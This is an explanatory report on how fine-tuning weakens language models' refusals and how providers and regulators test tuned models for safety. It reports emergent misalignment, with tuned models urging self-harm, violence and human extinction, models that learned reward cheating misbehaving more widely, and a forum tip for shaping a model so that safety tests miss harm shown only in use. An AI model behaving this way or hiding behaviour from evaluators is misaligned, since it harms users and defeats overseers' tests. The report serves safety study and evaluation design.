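Some of the replies counted as harmful in the Canadian study were harmless. Models fine-tuned on one-word answers began giving them to every prompt. Asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, a Llama model fine-tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE", which Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

Such errors can be large. Tuning the larger Qwen model on ARC appeared to raise its harmful-response rate from 6.8% to 35.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues traced the large swings in the Qwen scores on ARC and BoolQ to incoherent or irrelevant replies and unreliable judgements. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text, and found that the smaller Qwen model's harm scores rose with it.

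The hospital's model could easily have this problem, because it learns to answer with diagnosis codes. If it replied "E11.9" to a request for a bomb recipe, a judge might count that as a harmful answer, and the provider might reject a harmless model. But short answers are not always safe. The researchers cite work in which models answered harmful requests that had been rewritten as multiple-choice questions. They recommend checking coherence as well as safety, and suggest writing harmful test requests in the format the tuned model expects.

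Even when a model's answers make sense, its measured safety depends on the judge and the prompts. A second judge, which checked whether each answer complied with the request, usually counted more failures than Llama Guard because a model can respond to a dangerous question with harmless advice. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. After tuning on mathematics, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. A reported safety loss therefore means little unless the provider names the prompts and the judge.

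### Tuning that tries to protect refusals

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a correction that a provider can apply after LoRA tuning. SafeLoRA compares the model's weights before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and treats the difference as the direction of safe behaviour. If part of the customer's tuning points too far from that direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the component along it.

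The table gives accuracy first and the harmful-response rate second, both in per cent. The ordinary version shown is the most accurate from all settings and epochs. For SafeLoRA, the researchers reported both the most accurate version and the safest.

| Model and task | Before tuning | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
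| Llama 8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Llama 8B, ARC | 76.4 / 5.1 | 85.6 / 6.5 | 85.6 / 5.2 | 82.8 / 1.8 |
| Llama 8B, BoolQ | 72.0 / 5.1 | 90.8 / 7.8 | 90.7 / 10.0 | 90.4 / 7.1 |
| Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| Qwen 8B, ARC | 86.4 / 6.8 | 91.0 / 35.8 | 91.8 / 18.6 | 91.5 / 18.3 |
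| Qwen 8B, BoolQ | 87.3 / 6.8 | 91.3 / 7.1 | 90.9 / 8.2 | 90.3 / 6.5 |

On GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by 22.5 points and lowered its safety by 1.8 points. The most accurate SafeLoRA version kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and was safer than the original model, but the safest version lost most of it. For Qwen on the same task, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety.

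SafeLoRA failed on Science10k. Ordinary tuning made both models slightly safer, whereas the most accurate SafeLoRA versions were less accurate than the ordinarily tuned models and more harmful than the original models. A provider could not have predicted this from the method, so it would have to test each tuned model even if the customer had used a protective technique.

Many of the differences in the table are also small compared with chance variation. For Llama on GSM8K, the safety loss of 1.8 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.4 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

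Newer fine-tuning methods may preserve more safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) introduces one that protects the internal features a model uses to refuse. In the paper's own tests on GSM8K, ordinary LoRA substantially weakened refusals in two models, while the new method preserved them much better with competitive accuracy.

### The same training, a different score

A number called the random seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and data with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model after four epochs, the harmful-response rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Cao and colleagues found a median gap of 5 points between the highest and lowest results from three seeds, and a maximum gap of 26.

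Chance also affects each answer, because a model usually picks its next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In Fraser's study, one tuned model received the same request for insults about Asian students twice. Its first reply scolded the user, and its second was a xenophobic attack. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harm score of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

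These two kinds of variation matter for different decisions. A provider approving one finished model can ignore the other seeds, because the weights no longer change, but it should ask each question more than once. Seeds matter if the customer retrains the model every month, since one version passing is weak evidence that the next will. They also matter when comparing training methods, because a 5-point drop in the harm score from a single run of a protective technique may be luck.

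Fraser and colleagues also looked for the cause of the damage. They kept the questions from the training data but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Training on these did far less harm, which suggests that the unfamiliar content, not training as such, weakens refusals.

### Training on rewards that a program can check

Tuning on rewards may reduce safety less than tuning on examples. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied rewards for mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer. This training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The researchers tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, before and after tuning. The harmful-response rate of the reward-tuned models fell by 3.2 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). For two models tuned on worked examples,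 it rose by almost 25 percentage points.

Some models became less safe, which the average does not show. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, the rate fell only in two versions of a mathematics model that had started at 63%. It rose by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points in the other four reward-tuned models. The largest rise, from 9.9% to 15.7%, was in the biggest model and is too large to attribute to random variation in the answers.

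The paper also offers a theory of why safety should survive. Suppose that a model responds to a prompt by choosing among several paths, or styles of answer. Path *r* earns the reward with probability *g(r)* and is safe with probability *s(r)*. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each path by *w(r)* = e^(*g(r)*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It follows that:

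change in safety = covariance of *s* and *w* ÷ average of *w*

Both terms use the starting model's probabilities. If safe and unsafe paths are equally successful, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

For example, suppose a model is equally likely to take a careful path or a blunt one. The careful path succeeds 40% of the time and is safe 99% of the time, while the blunt path succeeds 60% of the time and is safe 95% of the time. If β is 0.1, training makes the model choose the blunt path 88% of the time, and its overall safety falls from 97% to about 95.5%. If both paths had been equally safe, its overall safety would not have changed.

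The result holds only if each path keeps its success and safety rates during training and training reaches the ideal solution. For there to be no safety loss, success and safety must also be unrelated. The researchers argue that this holds when the reward is zero outside the intended task. But their theory treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for mathematics and for requests about explosives, so training on one can affect how it responds to the other.

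If success and safety are related, the theory still gives an upper limit on the change in safety, based on how far training has shifted the probabilities of the paths. In the example above, the limit is 76 percentage points, while the actual loss is 1.5. The researchers trained with much weaker penalties (β of 0.001 or less), which would raise the limit in the example to 100 points. A provider could not use such a loose limit as a safety guarantee.

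In the closest comparison, the reward-tuned models also gained less. Reward tuning raised the biggest model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one extra problem out of 30. The two versions tuned on worked examples scored 53.3% and 60.0%. Their training data was different and more demanding, so the method may not explain the whole gap. But a customer who needed to solve hard problems would have wanted one of these versions, even though they were less safe. Reward tuning is not always safe either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models that learned to cheat for rewards went on to misbehave more widely.

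### Emergent misalignment

This wider misbehaviour is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes how a model behaves far outside it. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included advice to users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity.

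Weakened refusals are dangerous mainly to people whom a model's users want to harm. Emergent misalignment can also harm a user who asks an innocent question, and a test that uses only harmful requests might miss it.

Researchers have since produced the effect with wrong advice on many subjects and even with data that looks harmless. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, proposes one explanation, which is that models pick up a malicious persona from their original training text and that tuning on bad behaviour strengthens it. The researchers tuned GPT-4o on examples and o3-mini on rewards, using graders they wrote to give higher scores to vulnerable code or inaccurate advice.

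Emergent misalignment is less consistent than the early reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that only 2 of the 12 open models tested showed it consistently across seeds, and that the cases were concentrated among the largest models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers did induce misalignment, but it was sensitive to trivial features of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure it almost instantly, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned.

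In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a more careful test. They tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem, then used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data and excluded incoherent answers, which avoids Llama Guard's error. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no misalignment.

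The control results are reassuring for the hospital group, because its correctly coded notes are much more like the control data than like insecure code. But models with nearly the same overall misalignment score could behave badly in quite different ways, so an average harm score could hide a large loss of safety in one category, such as dangerous content.

### Do gains and losses rise together?

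In the Canadian results, larger capability gains did not consistently come with larger safety losses. With ordinary tuning, both of the larger models made their biggest gains on Science10k, 26 points for Llama and 54 for Qwen, and both became slightly safer. On BoolQ, Llama gained only 19 points and had a safety loss of 2.7. Accuracy also kept rising in the later epochs, while harm usually fell.

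The loss of safety seems to depend more on the type of data and the training method than on the size of the gain. Cho's biggest model is the best evidence for a trade-off, since the versions that became much better at hard mathematics also became much more harmful. Even there, the two example-tuned versions had similar mathematics scores, but one gave harmful answers to 28% of the largest prompt set and the other to 50%, so the customer could have had roughly the same gain with a much smaller loss.

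It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models, because nearly all of the safety results come from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and size has no consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models that Cao and colleagues tuned with LoRA, the worst harmful-response rate was 34% at 8 billion weights, 36% at 14 billion and 22% at 32 billion. Emergent misalignment, however, appeared mostly in the largest of the 12 open models.

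A provider's own safeguards may matter more than a model's size. Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, through OpenAI's service, using the same kinds of general data that had made the open models more harmful. The tuned versions were safer on average than the original. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added protections during or after training, but they could not see what these were. One tuned version did produce a threat to kill someone for voting, which the original had not done. Still, the overall result was very different from what Qi's team had found with GPT-3.5 Turbo through the same service two years earlier.

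Experiments on open models therefore show what fine-tuning can do when no safeguards protect the model's refusals, and they probably overstate the loss of safety in a well-defended service. They may also overstate the gain for customers, because a frontier model starts out more capable. A provider would have to measure both on its own models with its own safeguards running. Outsiders would find those figures hard to check, especially now that OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

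## How do fine-tuning services decide now, and what do AI rules require?

OpenAI and Microsoft have published outlines of how they decide whether a customer may use a fine-tuned model. Each company sets fixed safety limits in advance and blocks any model that exceeds them. Neither outline includes the model's improvement at the customer's task as a factor in the decision.

### OpenAI's gate

OpenAI screens the training data first. One customer posted their rejection message in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. According to the message, the file either contained too many examples that broke OpenAI's usage policies or was meant to make the model produce answers that would break them.

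After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harm. Three cover hate and threats, two cover self-harm, and two cover sexual content, one of which is for content involving minors. The other six are violence, instructions for illicit acts such as shoplifting, propaganda, other advice that breaks the company's policies, and two levels of sensitive data. None is specific to biological weapons or hacking, although the category for illicit acts could include requests about either.

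OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model that misses the threshold in any one of thirteen categories, regardless of its results in the others. It tells the customer which categories the model failed and suggests using that information to choose extra training examples before trying again. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test requests. OpenAI also said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them.

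### Microsoft's gate

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud platform, Foundry, and runs its own checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two stages. In the first, before training, software searches the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

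After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model, as it does when testing the original models, and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories. If the model gives too many, the customer cannot deploy it. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails at either stage.

Customers cannot change the thresholds. They can adjust the content filters that surround a model in use, but those settings do not affect the gate. This could be a problem for the hospital group, whose training data might include a psychiatric note about a patient's plan to kill himself, paired with the answer "R45.851", the diagnosis code for suicidal thoughts. The example is legitimate, but software that looks only for content about self-harm might reject it, and Microsoft's outline includes no step for the hospital to explain the example.

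Microsoft's service records only whether the model may be deployed, not its evaluation scores. It also does not store the training data for the evaluation, which protects customers' privacy. But without the scores, nobody can later see how close a model came to the limit, or check whether the models that pass are becoming less safe over the years. A drug regulator that kept only its final decisions would likewise be unable to reconsider a past approval.

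### What the gates leave out

OpenAI advises customers to measure the capability gain on data held back from training. Customers do this for their own use, comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original, and OpenAI does not use the result in its approval decision.

OpenAI blocks a model that is slightly over the limit even if it gained 30 points, and allows one that is slightly under even if it gained nothing. One advantage is that customers have no reason to exaggerate the gain.

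Neither gate measures how much fine-tuning reduces a model's safety either, although Microsoft already tests the original models in a similar way and could probably calculate this with little extra work. A fixed threshold also has statistical faults, mainly that a bad model can pass a small test by luck.

OpenAI does consider usefulness in some other decisions. OpenAI's *Safety checks* invites customers to apply for special access if their beneficial work in the life sciences depends on a less restricted service. The purpose of the work is a reason to relax a safeguard in that case, but never when OpenAI decides whether to allow fine-tuning.

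### The same data, a different result

Some customers have complained on public forums that the checks on fine-tuning jobs are inconsistent. Nobody has verified these complaints, and customers whose jobs ran smoothly had little reason to post, so we cannot tell from the complaints how common the problem is.

The thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a customer who tuned GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data, random seed and settings, and this time it failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, but didn't explain what had gone wrong.

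Other complaints concern data screening. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer described running two jobs at the same time on the same data, except that the instructions were labeled "system" in one and "developer" in the other. One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for newer models, although the company's public moderation tool had found nothing wrong with it. Someone else in the thread complained that OpenAI had blocked data a month after accepting it.

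A Microsoft customer reported a similar problem in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (2025). The customer wrote that the service had begun to mistake ordinary training images for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and now rejected files it had accepted a month earlier. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum did not know the cause but said OpenAI had probably made its rules stricter. If so, OpenAI's change affected which training files Microsoft's service accepted.

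Several people in the thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* finished training and then received an error from a test called "refusals_v3", which had failed to run for categories such as hate. In a similar thread, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, another user suggested a way to pass the test, which was to train the model with very specific instructions that were unlikely to appear elsewhere, so that the new behaviour would stay within the customer's application.

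That advice is sensible for an honest customer because it may protect the model's refusals in other settings. But if a tuned model behaves differently when it receives the customer's instructions, a test without those instructions will miss any harm that appears only in use.

A provider may have good reasons to change its tests, such as discovering a new kind of misuse, but a pass means little if nobody knows which version of the test the provider used. Publishing a version number and date with each result would solve much of this problem. The name "refusals_v3" suggests that OpenAI already numbers its tests.

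### Which services remain open

The hospital group could not apply to OpenAI today. The company is closing its fine-tuning service in stages and retiring the models customers have tuned. The table combines the dates OpenAI has published.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer train new ones. |
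| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, including tuned versions. |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start training jobs. |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including tuned versions. |

A customer who trains a model in the last days of the service will have little more than a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it does in some cases.

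OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting them is cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passage does not mention safety. Customers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that the company wanted the computing power for other things.

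OpenAI's stated reason is, in effect, that fine-tuning now adds less capability than it used to. The company now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, so a hospital's tuned GPT-4.1 would have to outperform an untuned GPT-6 Luna to show any gain. The argument is plausible for tasks that depend on following a format, but weaker for tasks that depend on private knowledge or on a skill with few examples in the original training data.

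Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that monitors AI systems. Voss argues that a small group of specialist companies are training models more than ever, while most businesses now improve the prompts and tools around a model instead. If Voss is right, future applicants will be fewer and more expert, and a provider could examine each one more closely.

Microsoft remains the main route to fine-tuning OpenAI's models. It offers reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and, by invitation, for GPT-5. It has also extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing customers, and said it would be the only company still offering it from April 2026. Microsoft's outline of its safety checks names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it is unclear from the outline which checks a tuned GPT-5 must pass.

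Newer services give customers more control over the training itself. In November 2026 Microsoft opened a public preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training program and Microsoft supplies the chips (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Tinker, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, also lets customers choose their own data, training program and measure of success. Providers learn less from screening a file of examples in these services, because the same examples can have very different effects depending on what the customer's program rewards.

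Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still tune Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Google puts content filters around Gemini and lets customers adjust some of them, and Amazon sells optional filters called Guardrails. Such filters can reduce harm, but they are not a way to decide whether a tuned model is safe enough to use.

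Anthropic began offering fine-tuning for Claude in 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that several generations have since replaced. Anthropic said its method preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but the announcement did not give a margin for safety loss that a customer's model had to meet.

The French company Mistral has offered fine-tuning as a service since 2024, but it also publishes the weights of many of its models, which anyone can download and tune without passing Mistral's checks. Customers who don't want to run their own hardware can tune Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, through Microsoft.

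Most of these services offer models that are older or smaller than the companies' best. This limits the damage a tuned model could do, but also the benefit.

### Thinking Machines compares its models with others

In 2026, Thinking Machines decided whether to publish the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, by assessing whether their release would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*).

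The company gathered evidence in three ways. It ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge, ordinary misuse and harmful content in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that they might deceive or sabotage. Finally, the company tuned versions of both models to obey harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

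The obedient versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with other open models. The outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find them "meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models". Thinking Machines released both on this evidence.

Thinking Machines' test is closer to a non-inferiority test than OpenAI's or Microsoft's gate is, because it measures a model against a comparator and tolerates small differences. But the company did not publish a margin that would define "meaningfully". The burden of proof also seems to be reversed, since a model can pass simply because testers did not look long enough to find a weakness.

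Using existing open models as the comparator is also a problem, because each new release becomes part of the standard for the next. If each company released a model with safeguards slightly weaker than the existing average, every model might pass while safeguards declined across the field. The similar problem in drug trials is called biocreep.

Thinking Machines wants to release open models because it believes they are a public good, but it did not use Inkling's benefit to justify a larger risk. It acknowledged that its framework was incomplete and that it had not yet decided how uncertainty should affect a release.

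Thinking Machines emphasises supervision of the models that customers tune through Tinker. It keeps the weights, so it can monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also applies to modified versions of its models. Customers may not deliberately remove the built-in safeguards, and if they offer a model to the public they must disclose its known material risks. The policy sets no limit on how much safety a model may lose by accident, which is the usual problem when customers train on harmless data.

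### When a customer becomes a provider in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document how they trained them, among other things. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

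A customer who changes a model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained that this should happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that is so, it chose a measure of computing power:

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

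Companies often keep a model's training compute secret. A customer who cannot find or estimate it should instead use a third of the Act's threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The hospital group would be nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each word, or piece of a word, in the data. Suppose the released model has 200 billion weights, and the hospital trains it three times over on 20,000 notes of 1,000 words each. That makes 60 million words, so:

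6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10⁷) = 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is about 46,000 times higher. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed it at present. A customer whose modification did would become responsible only for that modification, not for the original developer's work, but if the model had systemic risk, the customer would still have to assess that risk.

Computing power is easy to calculate and gives businesses a clear answer, but it is a poor measure of lost safety. Qi's team removed most of a model's refusals with only ten examples, while a hospital could fine-tune a model with far more computing power and do less harm. The guideline was meant to settle who has to comply with the Act, so it is not evidence that smaller modifications are safe.

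The guideline also does not suit hosted services well, because the customer chooses the data but the provider runs the training on its own machines and can refuse to deploy the result. Below the threshold, the customer does not take on a provider's duties, and the original company's duties apply mainly to its own model. A tuned model can therefore reach users without anyone having to file a separate assessment of it under these rules.

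### "Similarly safe or safer"

The EU's Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, such as those that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

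Signatories must decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They normally define tiers of dangerous capability. These tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may add other measures, such as how often a model behaves badly or how likely harm is. They must justify why meeting these criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and may go ahead only if the model meets them.

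They must also leave a safety margin for test errors and later improvements in the model. This margin keeps a model further from the limit, so it is almost the opposite of a non-inferiority margin, which allows some harm.

The Code does not list benefit to customers among the grounds for accepting a risk. A company has some freedom to choose its criteria and might try to include benefits, but it would still have to show that the risk itself was acceptable. A large gain in medical coding would be a poor argument for accepting a model that gives more help with weapons.

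The Code comes closest to a comparative test in its rules on "similarly safe or safer" models. The comparator is a safe reference model. It must already be on the market, and unless its release came before the Code's publication, it must have gone through the full assessment. The company has to know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. For each systemic risk, a new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

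- The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the harm could occur.
- The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks are all "lower than or equal (within a negligible margin of error)" to those of the reference model.
- The company knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has increased.

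The "margin of error" covers imprecise measurement, not a real loss of safety. If a provider knew that tuning had raised a model's rate of harmful answers about biological weapons from 2% to 3%, it could hardly call the model similarly safe, however much the customer had gained.

A company whose model fails this comparison can still release it if the company carries out the full assessment and finds the risk acceptable. Passing mainly reduces the work of assessment, for instance by letting the company do without independent outside evaluators. The Code thus allows some loss of safety in principle, but a model with any known loss must go through the full process.

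The Code requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to defeat them, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. This may be the more important duty for a fine-tuning service, and it applies before any customer arrives. A signatory that lets customers tune its model therefore has to consider how they could weaken the model's refusals. The signatory can do this once for the whole service, without judging the benefits of each customer's fine-tuning.

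### American laws and company policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards that total. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

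The law does not specify how much a tuned model must change to count as substantially modified, and a provider could make thousands of tuned models without any of them reaching that threshold. The law also does not set an acceptable level of risk. It does not require companies to weigh benefits, but they may do so if they describe their methods honestly.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban in favour of transparency. Under the ban, a company might have argued that a large benefit made a risk reasonable, since American courts often weigh usefulness against danger when they decide whether someone has been careless.

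Companies' own safety policies also concentrate on catastrophic harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to reassess a model's dangers when it significantly changes how people can use the model, such as by enabling fine-tuning. This covers the decision to open a fine-tuning service for a model but does not require the same review of each customer's version. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise start from dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and would hardly apply to a coding model that had become slightly more willing to explain shoplifting.

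In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI before it, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* from the news outlet Transformer. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to drug approval because it would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A customer's fine-tuned version would need its own approval only if the final text or the regulator treated it as a separate model. The regulator could weigh the customer's benefit only if Congress set a standard that allowed it to.

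## How would a non-inferiority test for safety work on a tuned model?

OpenAI and Microsoft check each tuned model against a fixed limit. A non-inferiority test would instead compare the tuned model with the released one. The provider would presume that tuning had made the model unacceptably less safe, and approve it only if the data ruled that out. Researchers have already worked out most of the method for other kinds of update, such as new versions of medical software and compressed copies of language models.

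### The steps in order

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, describe a procedure for deciding whether an updated model may replace the one in use. A fine-tuning service could adapt it as follows:

1. The provider lists the categories of harm and sets a margin for each one. It also chooses the judge and the error rate it will tolerate, all before seeing any results.
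2. The customer trains as many versions as it likes, compares them on separate development data and submits one. Nobody may change that version afterwards.
3. The provider sends the same fresh prompts to the submitted version and the released model, and records both answers to every prompt.
4. For each category, the provider calculates the largest safety loss that is still consistent with the data. The model passes if this figure is below the margin in every category.
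5. If the model fails, the customer keeps using the released model. A repaired version counts as a new attempt and needs new prompts.

The released model is a dependable fallback because its safety loss relative to itself is zero by definition. If the hospital group's coding model failed the test, the group would lose the 8-point accuracy gain but could keep using the released model with the lookup tool.

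The prompts must be fresh because a customer who had seen them could train the model to refuse those and little else. They must also be reasonably independent of one another. If the provider wrote 184 requests and paraphrased each ten times, the 1,840 prompts might contain little more information than the original 184, and the usual formulas would understate the uncertainty. The submitted version must stay frozen because safety results vary from one training run to the next, as Fraser and colleagues found.

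### Harm not detected and harm ruled out

A provider could apply a margin in three ways, which give very different protection. The table shows how often each rule approves a model it should reject, in two examples from Zhang and colleagues. In the first, the model is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The second is a simulation with 32 categories and 512 test items in each. One category is 2.2 points worse, just over the margin of 2, and the rest have improved.

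| Rule | The model passes if | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | the measured loss is within the margin | 6.7% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | the data fail to show a loss beyond the margin | 55.8% | 99.7% |
| Harm ruled out | the data exclude a loss beyond the margin | 0.08% | 2.6% |

Under the "no harm detected" rule, a small or sloppy test makes approval more likely, as it would in drug trials, and testing more categories makes this worse. A provider that tests 32 categories will get some false alarms by chance, and the standard remedy is to require stronger evidence of harm in each one. In the simulation, this raised the share of harmful approvals from 92.7% with one category to 99.7% with 32. The simulated loss was only a fifth of a point over the margin, so 99.7% is close to the worst case, and the rule would catch larger losses more often. But the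 first example shows that it can miss even a very large loss when the data are noisy.

Some recent gates make no allowance for chance. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing chatbot, in which a new build must meet five fixed limits, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%. If such a gate used 100 safety prompts, a build with 5 failures would meet that limit, although its true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

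A gate that tolerates no measured rise can err in the other direction. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions given to Claude Haiku 4.5 and rejected any revision that increased unsafe behaviour. It rejected one revision because a platform error had deleted a test result, leaving 1 failure in 89, which the gate counted as an increase over 1 in 90.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) came closer to the drug regulators' method, although it measured capability and not safety. Yuan tuned a model with 4 billion weights and tested it on three tasks involving company filings. Before the main experiment, Yuan set a margin of 5 points in either direction that the model had to stay within on each task. The model lost 0.55 points on extracting details from text, and the data ruled out a change as large as 5 points. It lost 30 points on choosing the right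 category for a query. On writing structured commands for software tools, the measured loss was 3.52 points, but one of the two confidence intervals extended beyond the margin, so Yuan did not count the ability as preserved.

### Counting the disagreements

The two models answer the same prompts, so the provider can compare them prompt by prompt. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, developed this approach at Amazon to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper had also made it less accurate. They adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the prompts on which one model succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which model is better.

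Suppose the provider sends the hospital's tuned model and the released model 1,840 fresh prompts about fraud, with these invented results:

| | Tuned model safe | Tuned model harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Released model safe | 1,722 | 46 |
| Released model harmful | 28 | 44 |

Tuning turned 46 answers harmful and 28 safe. If *h* and *s* are those two counts and *n* is the number of prompts, then:

safety loss = (*h* − *s*) ÷ *n* = 18 ÷ 1,840 = 0.98 points

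standard error = √(*h* + *s* − (*h* − *s*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = 0.47 points

upper bound = 0.98 + 1.645 × 0.47 = 1.75 points

The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so a model whose true loss equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing. Drug regulators usually allow only a 2.5% chance, which requires a multiplier of 1.96 and would raise the bound to 1.89 points.

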